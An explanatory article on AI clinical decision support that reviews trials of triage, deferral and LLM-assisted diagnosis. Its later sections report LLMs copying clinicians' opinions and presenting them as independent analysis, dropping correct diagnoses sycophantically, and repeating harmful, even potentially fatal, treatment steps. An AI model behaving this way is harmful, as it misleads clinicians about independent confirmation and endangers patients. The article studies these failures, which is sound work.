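# Human-in-the-loop clinical decision support: feedback between diagnostic AI and clinicians, and its effects on speed and safety

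## What clinical decision support is and what the clinician does in it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision the clinician makes. Examples include drug-interaction warnings and programs that mark possible bleeds on head scans. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn patterns from past records and images. Advocates of pairing such software with a clinician usually claim that the software makes care faster and the clinician makes it safe. Whether either claim holds depends a good deal on what the software produces and what the clinician must do before anything happens to the patient.

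Official definitions are often wider. The US government's health technology office, in ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, also counts documentation templates, general reference material and tools for patients. Those matter less here, because they leave no AI judgement for a clinician to accept or reject. The outputs that do come in roughly five kinds:

- A diagnosis, or a ranked list of possible ones. The clinician compares it with the patient in the room.
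- A risk score, such as the probability of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. A number does not contain a plan, so the clinician still has to choose what to do about it.
- An alert, which interrupts. Software might warn of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The doctor acts on the warning or dismisses it.
- A reordered worklist, which changes the scan a radiologist opens next. The radiologist need not do anything at all for it to work.
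- A critique of the clinician's own plan. A warning against giving certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma is an old, rule-based version. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read notes and write diagnoses, plans or critiques, can comment on the whole plan.

### Who has to approve what

Strictly, a human is "in the loop" when a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, but people use the phrase for almost any arrangement that involves a clinician. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls it "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. An AMIA diagram distinguishes a human in the loop from two alternatives. With a human *on* the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, the AI decides and acts without anyone reviewing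 the decision.

A good way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If a radiologist must sign an AI-drafted report, no report goes out until they do. An automated insulin pump monitored by a nurse changes the dose even if the nurse does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a causal analysis of human involvement in AI systems, defines human-on-the-loop in much the same way: the process reaches a decision by default, and the human can only prevent, modify or override it. An example with no review at all is a system the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

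How much the AI does is separate from who approves its work. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for medical AI agents, and the lower two require the clinician's approval. At the lowest level, the agent answers queries or pre-fills a report template. At the middle level, it breaks up the task, runs specialised tools and presents a finished synthesis. The clinician has the same formal authority at both levels, but probably has a much better chance of spotting a mistake in one pre-filled field than in the result of a dozen automated steps. At the top level, the agent runs an entire workflow with minimal oversight, which no current system fully does. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) points out that medicine has no standard scale of AI autonomy like aviation's.

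Approving AI output can involve checking and correcting it. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, describe a Singapore hospital where the software presented each finding on a chest X-ray as a tag, with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist agreed or disagreed. Across 1,054 X-rays, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Each removal is an override, a clinician's decision not to follow an AI output. These radiologists were not simply clicking "accept", but the figures do not show who was right, since the only reference standard was a single reading by a radiologist without AI, with no follow-up scan or tissue sample to check it.

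A clinician's approval also takes time, and US device rules reflect that. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), some decision support is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The agency considers this condition unmet for urgent decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time. So a risk score for future cardiovascular events can stay outside device regulation, but not if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), arguing that time pressure and institutional constraints make much human-in-the-loop review symbolic.

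### A scan that moves down the queue

When the software rates a chest X-ray as normal, the X-ray drops below the flagged ones in the queue, and on a busy night it can wait hours before anyone opens it. It is unclear whether a human is in the loop during that wait, because no clinician has yet checked the rating that lowered the X-ray's priority.

When software triages X-rays, a radiologist still eventually reads each one, makes the diagnosis and signs a report. Under the US rule for radiology triage software, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and standard care remains the default for every case.

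No human is in the loop for the order of reading, because nobody approved the new order before it took effect. The rule covers prioritising urgent scans, but moving some scans up also moves the rest down. If a senior radiologist watches the whole list and can pull a scan forward, the ordering has a human on the loop. If everybody just opens whatever is at the top, nobody reviews the order, even though a list that anyone could scroll through might technically meet the on-the-loop definition. At the Singapore hospital, radiologists ruled on every finding, but the same product's four urgency levels set the reading order without anyone's approval. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a human is in the loop for a particular decision, but not for a whole product.

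One might object that a place in a queue isn't a decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* leaves the legal side of that open, though it cites a ruling by the EU's top court that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. For the patient, what matters is the wait, and the wait can be long. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays, using arrival and reporting times from a university hospital in Hamburg. They paid particular attention to pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse:

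| How the worklist runs | Average time to report (minutes) | Longest time to report (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 80 | 890 |
| AI sorting, model misses 18% of pneumothoraces | 36 | 1,178 |
| AI sorting, model misses 5% | 37 | 1,293 |
| AI sorting (18% missed) plus a limit on waiting | 39 | 979 |

In the simulation, AI sorting more than halved the average delay but pushed the longest to nearly 20 hours, because a pneumothorax that the model misses goes to the back of the queue. Tuning the model to miss fewer did not fix this. Most of the improvement came from a simple rule that moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited past a set limit, but the longest delay was still longer than without AI. Real delays may be shorter because the simulation leaves out calls from ward doctors worried about a particular X-ray, but those calls are a form of human supervision that the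 software does not supply.

### Why most alarms can be false

Three numbers describe how often such software is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that it flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Sensitivity feeds directly into waiting times. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a paper by FDA staff, write the average wait of a diseased patient under AI triage as

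W(diseased) = Se × W(flagged) + (1 − Se) × W(unflagged)

where Se is the sensitivity and each W is an average wait. In their model the radiologist reads every flagged scan before any unflagged one. A patient whom the AI misses therefore waits behind all the flagged scans, false alarms included.

There may be a lot of those. Suppose 10,000 people have a scan, 1% of them have the disease, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

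| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are right, about 8%, even though the software is working properly. Healthy people outnumber sick ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If 10% of the patients had the disease, the same software's alarms would be right half the time. This is one reason a tool that looks excellent on a test set full of sick patients can frustrate clinicians on a general ward.

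A clinician who dismissed every alarm unread would be correct eleven times out of twelve. Those odds make alert fatigue, meaning declining attention to alerts when many of them are false or unhelpful, fairly understandable, but it is also how clinicians miss the 90 real cases. The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is correct 99.9% of the time, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. The FDA guidance divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because nothing prompted it). The 10 missed patients in the table are at risk of an error of omission.

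### History: from typed questions to language models

Sridharan and colleagues trace one of the earliest approaches to computer-aided diagnosis in radiography to 1963. The best-known advisory programs of the 1970s used if-then rules that programmers wrote with specialists. One of them, Stanford University's MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The doctor answered a long series of typed questions at a terminal, then judged the recommendation. In a blinded evaluation from 1979, outside experts rated MYCIN's choices in ten meningitis cases at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists. It never entered routine use, mainly because the doctor had to retype what was already in the chart, a session could take half an hour, and somebody had to maintain hundreds of rules.

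Computer-aided detection in mammography reached US clinics in the late 1990s and required much less typing than earlier systems. The radiologist read the images first, then checked the spots that the software had marked. The software relied on handcrafted features, which are image properties that engineers chose in advance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with the features that later deep learning systems learn from data. Screening finds only a handful of cancers per thousand women, so nearly all the marks were false. In a 2007 study of 43 US facilities in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that specificity fell and biopsies rose by about a fifth where facilities adopted the software, with no clear gain in cancers found.

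Hospital risk scores began on paper. A nurse added up points for pulse, breathing and blood pressure, and called a doctor if the total was high. Electronic records later let software recalculate such scores continuously and send alerts. The clinician still had to decide what to do about a given probability, and the scores helped less than hoped when staff had no agreed response to them or already knew the patient was ill.

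LLMs avoid MYCIN's retyping problem because they can work from notes as clinicians write them. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) describes models that summarise records, identify missing or conflicting information and propose diagnoses. Clinicians now have to judge fluent prose, and a plausible suggestion can sway them even when it is wrong.

They have also made it less obvious what the clinician adds. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that clinician and AI together outperform either one alone, but it is a narrative review that did not pool results, so it cannot establish that as a general rule. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an editorial in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites studies in which AI alone beat clinicians who had access to the same AI on complex reasoning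 tasks. Although the editorial notes that such tests do not cover the breadth or depth of practice, they show that adding a clinician does not automatically improve the answer.

### Two kinds of feedback, and how to measure the result

MYCIN's rules changed only when a programmer edited them, however many doctors rejected its advice. Newer systems allow more feedback between clinicians and AI. In within-case feedback, the clinician and the AI change each other's answers about one patient. For example, the doctor mentions a recent trip abroad, the model revises its list of possible diagnoses, and the doctor orders a different test. Across-case feedback uses clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes as data to change the AI for later patients. AMIA similarly distinguishes a "clinical loop" at the point of care from a "learning loop" of monitoring and model updates.

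Some systems don't fit clearly into either category. Das, Adams and Corva (2026) use "closed-loop" for AI in which an expert's correction refines the output without retraining the model. That looks like within-case feedback, unless the system stores the correction and applies it to the next patient. Their search for studies of human-in-the-loop systems after deployment returned 3,466 records, of which 15 qualified, so the published evidence on live feedback was thin as of mid-2025.

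Speed can be measured in several ways. Reading time is the time a clinician spends interpreting one scan, slide or record. Turnaround time runs from a completed test to its finished report, but Sridharan and colleagues measured it from the start of a reading session, so their figures do not measure how long patients waited. Time to treatment runs from arrival, or another stated starting point, to the start of treatment. A tool can greatly shorten reading time without changing time to treatment.

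Measures of safety and quality also need to be divided into process measures and patient outcomes. A process measure records what clinicians did, such as whether the recorded diagnosis was appropriate. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as death, disability or failed treatment. Researchers favour process measures because they respond sooner and need fewer patients, but a better process does not guarantee a better outcome, because the illness may clear up regardless or the pharmacy may not stock the right drug. Measures of the collaboration itself are even further removed from the patient. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians.

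The stronger studies are randomised. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as clinicians or hospitals, to use the tool or not, because a doctor who learns something from the AI with one patient cannot unlearn it for the next. In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the tool and switches to it on a randomly assigned date. Many such trials report an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event with the tool divided by the odds without it. For example, if treatment failure falls from 20% to 15% of patients, the odds ratio is about 0.71.

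## How the work is divided between AI and clinician

The same model can help or get in the way, depending on whether the clinician sees its answer before or after forming a view, and on whether a clinician looks at the case at all. Most systems follow one of five designs, or mix them:

- AI opinion first. The clinician enters the case, the AI lists likely diagnoses and next steps, and the clinician reads the list before settling on an answer.
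- Clinician opinion first. The clinician works up the case alone and writes down an answer. Only then does the AI's opinion appear, and the clinician keeps or revises the answer.
- Background critic. The clinician works as usual while the AI checks the notes, and a warning appears only if something looks wrong. AI Consult, an LLM tool in Kenyan primary care clinics, works roughly this way.
- Sorting by risk. The AI scores every case before a clinician opens it, and the score sets how much clinician time the case gets.
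- Deferral. The AI attempts every case, settles those it handles well enough, and passes the rest to a clinician.

When the AI gives an opinion or a critique, the clinician still handles every patient, and the AI's input only changes what they know when they decide. Sorting and deferral can save far more labour because they limit which patients the clinician attends to and for how long, but a patient whom the AI wrongly rates as low-risk gets less human attention than before, or none.

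A background critic avoids one problem with AI opinions, because the clinician has no AI answer to copy unless a warning appears. But it can only check what the clinician has written down, and most of its warnings about rare mistakes will be false, as with alarms about rare diseases.

### Should the AI or the clinician go first?

The usual worry about showing the AI's answer first is anchoring, where the clinician stays too close to that answer. Having the clinician answer first keeps their judgment independent, but an LLM that can see the clinician's answer tends to echo it.

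Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*, tested both orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4, customised only with a long prompt. In the AI-first arm, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the AI's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and wrote down up to three of each. In the AI-second arm, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or UpToDate, an online medical reference. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

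Both arms also had a synthesis step. The AI built a table of the candidate diagnoses, marked whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed each one, and listed the evidence for and against. Physicians could then question the AI in free text. The table was optional in the AI-first arm. It was supposed to appear automatically in the AI-second arm, but the model left it out in 10% of those cases.

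Physicians who did not know where an answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale:

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI, then revision | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract puts AI alone at 90%, which seems to be the median of 89.5% rather than the average.)

Physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but whether they saw its answer first or second made little difference overall. The gap of about 3 points between the two groups could easily be chance, and the trial was only big enough to detect a gap of 10. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a real patient most directly. Anchoring may still be a risk despite this result, because GPT-4 was mostly right on these six cases, and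 anchoring on a mostly right answer raises scores. If the AI had made more errors, physicians who saw its answer second might have scored higher.

The 75% baseline is also limited as a comparison because it comes from the AI-second physicians' own first answers. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again, and the trial had no group that took a second look without AI to measure that gain.

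One advantage of the AI-second order is that it leaves a record of how physicians' answers changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The order may take slightly longer, though. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case in the AI-second arm and 631 in the AI-first arm, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

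### When to hand a case to a person

An AI that defers needs a rule for which cases to hand over. The natural rule compares the errors that each side would be expected to make. The AI should defer case x when

E_AI(x) > E_clinician(x) + c

where E_AI(x) is the expected cost of the AI's errors on that case, E_clinician(x) is the expected cost of the clinician's errors on the same case, and c is the cost of the clinician's time. All three have to be in the same units.

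Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 100 units, a needless recall as 1, and a radiologist's time to read one mammogram as 0.05. If the AI estimates a 0.1% chance of cancer, clearing the mammogram has an expected loss of 0.1% of 100, or 0.1. A radiologist who would miss a quarter of such cancers and recall 1.5% of healthy women has an expected loss of 0.025 from missed cancers, 0.015 from needless recalls and 0.05 from reading time, or 0.09 in total. The AI should therefore defer to the radiologist, even though it estimates a 99.9% chance that there is no cancer. If the chance of cancer were 0.05%, the expected loss would be 0.05 for the AI and about 0.08 for the radiologist, so the AI should clear the mammogram itself.

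An AI should defer a case when a clinician is more likely to get it right. An AI that is only 60% sure should still keep a case if clinicians would do worse on it. People often describe deferral as handing over the cases that the AI is unsure about, which is a decent approximation but ignores how well the clinician would do.

Most hospitals don't know enough to apply the rule. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 1,000 of the mammograms it gives a 0.1% chance of cancer do show cancer. Everett and colleagues list well-calibrated confidence among the advances that could improve future LLM systems.

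The clinician's error rate is probably harder to estimate. The deferral rule requires the rate for the specific kind of case, not an average, and measuring it means following patients long enough to learn whether the clinician was right. The rate might also change once deferral starts. A radiologist who sees only difficult mammograms could get better at them, or could tire and make more errors.

Even with perfect data on errors, someone has to decide how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer. The value of c also depends on how busy the clinicians are. If a staff shortage doubled c in the example, the AI would keep the 0.1% case that it previously handed over. The right amount of deferral therefore differs between hospitals that run the same software.

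According to Everett and colleagues, Wilder and colleagues made partial progress toward this in 2020. They measured which cases pathologists struggled with when looking for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then trained a model to be strongest on those cases and to learn when to hand a case to a pathologist.

Under full deferral, no clinician reviews the cases the AI keeps. Sorting by risk can be more cautious, because clinicians can give low-scoring cases less attention but still review them.

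### Sorting mammograms by risk: the MASAI trial

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the ones that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. For the AI group, the steps were:

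1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with low scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two.
3. The software marked suspicious findings on the image to help the radiologists.
4. The radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves about 1.12. Since at least one radiologist read every woman's images, this implies that about one woman in eight got a second reader. In terms of the deferral rule, the software was estimating whether a second radiologist would prevent enough errors to be worth the time.

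The danger is that a cancer with a low score now gets one pair of eyes instead of two. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, the ones that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final results. The first row below is a calculation from their figures:

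| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed narrowly, since 1.18 is below 1.20. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women. Whether 44% less reading would justify that increase is a value judgement, and a 20% margin already treats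 an increase of that size as acceptable.

Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. This matches the counts, but chance could easily produce such a difference (p = 0.41). The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but only weak evidence that it is better.

The rise in sensitivity, however, was statistically significant (p = 0.031), at least for cancers overall and for invasive ones. This can happen without a clear change in interval cancers, because sensitivity in MASAI counts only known cancers and so rises when screening finds more of them, even if just as many turn up later. Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones probably would not have come to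 light within two years without the AI. Some must be slow cancers that radiologists caught early, which may well help those women. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them did harm. Later screening rounds and data on deaths would help to tell these apart.

Specificity was equal, so finding the extra cancers did not mean more false alarms. The software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious findings, and the trial tested these functions together, so it is less clear how much each contributed. My guess is that the sorting must account for nearly all of the saved work, while the marks could plausibly account for many of the extra cancers, but a trial that tested them separately would be much better evidence.

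The savings also depend on how many radiologists already read each mammogram, since a screening programme that uses only one has no second reading to cut. Fewer readings do not automatically shorten queues, either. In HealthDay (2026), lead author Jessie Gommers suggests that freeing radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but this is a hope that depends on how hospitals use the time.

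### How much LLM help adds to a diagnosis

MASAI tested software that read images and gave scores. No trial of comparable size has tested LLMs that suggest diagnoses, but there are now enough small studies to pool. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with an LLM were more accurate than those without one (Hedges' g = 0.20). An updated version pools 42 studies up to June 2026 and arrives at 0.22 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

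Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen result with LLM help is better than a randomly chosen one without it about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the help had no benefit.

LLM help seems to improve diagnosis slightly on average. The estimate barely changed between versions, which is a little surprising given how much models improved in the meantime, although the larger pool still includes studies of older models. The benefit varied a lot between models and medical fields, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations.

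### Does the pair beat either one alone?

The meta-analysis compares physicians who have an LLM with physicians who don't. It does not show whether physicians with an LLM outperform the LLM alone, so it addresses only half of the common claim that clinician and AI together outperform either one alone.

For the pair to win, the two must make different mistakes, and the clinician must be reasonably good at telling whose answer is right. Suppose an AI is right on 87 of 100 cases, a clinician is right on 75, and their errors are unrelated:

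| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 65 | 22 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 3 |

At least one of them is right in 97 cases, so the pair could get up to 10 more right than the AI's 87. But the clinician doesn't know which of them is right in a given case. To beat the AI, a clinician who keeps the correct answer in all 10 cases where only the clinician is right must also accept the AI's answer in more than 12 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right. A clinician who keeps the correct answer in only 5 of the 10 must accept the AI's in more than 17 of the 22. The weaker the clinician is relative to the AI, the harder it is for the pair to beat the AI.

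In the GPT-4 trials, physicians using AI have not outperformed AI alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI alone had the highest average score, though the difference from the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. An earlier trial, published by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues in 2024, used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot. Access to the chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' scores, and the chatbot alone scored significantly higher than the physicians using it. Everett and colleagues credit their custom workflow for the better result in the later trial. That may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

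The pattern is similar for treatment decisions. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial of 92 physicians. GPT-4 helped the physicians who used it, though they spent longer on each case, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as they did. All of these trials used a model that is now several generations old, so AI alone would probably do better now.

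Rahdari and colleagues also watched 12 clinicians use LLMs on difficult written cases. The clinicians mostly used the model to look things up or confirm what they already thought. They scanned the output for one confirming detail and moved on. This may explain part of the problem, because a clinician who reads that way will miss many of the 22 cases in which the AI could have corrected them.

Combining opinions has worked better in imaging. Radiology Business reported that in an international contest involving more than 300,000 mammograms, no single algorithm beat radiologists, but combining the best algorithms with one radiologist's assessment improved specificity. Those algorithms are now old. The researchers also merged the assessments statistically, so no radiologist had to decide when to believe the AI.

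### MAI-DxO and the limits of simulated cases

The gap between AI and doctors was much larger with Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Most medical AI takes in all the information about a patient at once, whereas MAI-DxO chooses what to ask and which tests to order as it goes (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which a single LLM plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work for consistency. They then agree on a question, a test or a final diagnosis.

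The patient is simulated too. A separate LLM holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it. If someone orders a test whose result isn't in the file, the LLM makes up a plausible one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the simulated replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic. Another LLM grades the final diagnosis. Physicians mostly agreed with its grades, and when they disagreed, they usually thought it was too strict.

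The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that, on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

There are good reasons not to conclude from this that AI is twice as good as doctors. One is that the physicians were restricted to working alone, whereas in practice a generalist with a baffling patient would call a specialist. The study did not test specialist teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 22% on the complex cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. That 14-point gain still left them 47 points below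 the AI's 83%.

Another objection is that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual. A system that is excellent at rare diseases might order too many tests for an ordinary patient with a cough. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, since they are more typical and MAI-DxO still led by 33 points. But *SDBench*, the benchmark's page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains that these cases come from hospital records that resemble discharge summaries, so somebody had already examined the patients and written up the findings clearly.

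This seems to me the most serious limit, and it also applies to the GPT-4 trials. In a written case, even the "AI alone" result depends on a clinician who noticed the rash, asked about the medication and left out irrelevant details. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and bring up unrelated matters. We don't know how much accuracy an AI would lose without that clinician, and testing on written cases can't answer this.

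The study also had no group of physicians who used MAI-DxO, so it cannot show whether adding a physician would raise or lower its 83% score. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently. This should help show how well the system works without a tidy case file, but the study as described would again compare AI with physicians rather than test them together.

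## How clinician and AI change each other's answers about one patient

Within-case feedback between a clinician and an AI can correct mistakes, but it can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. Take an invented patient, a 60-year-old woman who is short of breath and slightly feverish ten days after a knee operation. Her doctor suspects pneumonia, but she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The exchange could go wrong like this:

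1. The doctor types in the case and adds that it looks like pneumonia.
2. The model processes that opinion along with the symptoms, which makes it more likely to rank pneumonia first.
3. The model presents the list as its own analysis.
4. The doctor takes the list as confirmation, grows more confident, and orders antibiotics instead of a scan for clots.

The doctor's reaction in step 4 would be perfectly reasonable if the model had arrived at pneumonia without help.

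Good evidence supports step 2. In their trial, Everett and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. They later checked 58 cases and found that all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't.

There is less evidence for step 4. After the trial, 97% of the physicians who had shown the model their answers agreed that its recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, as did 96% of those who had consulted the AI first. Physicians therefore reported gaining confidence about as often when the AI's agreement partly repeated their own answers, but a single survey question can't show that this repetition caused the gain.

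### Context, agreement and copying

A model ought to change its answer when a clinician tells it something useful, so a change is not a fault in itself. It can come about in different ways:

- Useful context. The doctor mentions that the patient's left calf is swollen, and the model moves embolism up the list. Even a bare opinion can be useful, because a doctor who has examined the patient knows things that never made it into the notes.
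- Agreement for its own sake, or sycophancy. The model drops an answer because the user prefers another. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) tests for this by taking only cases that a model initially gets right, then pressing a wrong diagnosis over several turns. The model fails if its diagnosis is wrong after any of them.
- Unnoticed copying. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, call this "content steering". The clinician's diagnoses or tests appear in the model's answer more often than they would have otherwise, and the model presents them as its own.

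A clinician can see sycophancy when the model abandons an answer it has already given. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model stopped ranking the correct diagnosis first within one turn because a simulated patient believed in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome". Most doctors would notice that change. It is harder to spot when the model copies the clinician's opinion from the start, because there is no earlier answer to compare. To detect copying, someone has to run the same case again without that opinion.

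### How the clinician's list changes the AI's list

Lopez and colleagues made that comparison on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, which gave 21 settings in all. Each setting answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- The case alone.
- The case with expert context: a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, and sensible next steps.
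- The case with misleading context: the same list without the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

The models copied the clinician even though the prompt included an instruction not to. Their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list in 65.8% of runs when the input contained only the case, and in 93.5% when it also contained the expert's list.

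Expert context raised the share of runs that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading context lowered it by 5.4. Models differed enormously, as these figures, partly calculated from the study's results for each model, show:

| Runs that included the right diagnosis | Case alone | Expert context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 92% | 27% |
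| GPT-5 without reasoning | 75% | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 79% | 88% | 79% |

The misleading list left out the right diagnosis but included no argument against it, and GPT-4o then left that diagnosis out far more often too. A doctor can therefore steer a model away from a disease just by not thinking of it. More reasoning reduced the damage for GPT-5 from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher settings, but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

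Part of the gain from expert context must come from copying. The right diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a program with no medical knowledge could have included it every time by copying the whole list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate copying from better reasoning. In the table, GPT-4o gained 35 points from a good list and lost 30 from a bad one, which suggests that it mostly copied. Gemini 3 Pro gained 9 and lost nothing, which looks more like recognising a good suggestion. Expert context also raised the chance of ranking the right diagnosis first in every setting. Copying alone would not reliably do that, although a short list of good candidates makes the right one easier to pick.

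An expert who has already written down the right diagnosis gains little from reading it back. The 20.4 points measure how much the expert helped the AI, so they shouldn't be used to estimate the AI's benefit to the expert.

The researchers constructed the misleading lists themselves, but real physicians' wrong answers can have the same effect. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the answers of physicians in the earlier trial who had missed the diagnosis. In one case, which nine physicians had missed, the share of runs that included the right diagnosis fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. In another it fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in three others it stayed at 100%. I suspect a wrong opinion does the most damage when the model only narrowly reaches the right answer on its own, but five cases are too few to tell.

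### Harmful next steps that come back

A wrong diagnosis on a list may do no harm if the doctor orders the right test anyway. A harmful next step is more worrying. One of the cases involved pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12. The misleading next steps included high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets. Clinicians graded 246 such steps from all the cases by how much harm each could do, and the researchers counted how often the models repeated them:

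| Potential harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

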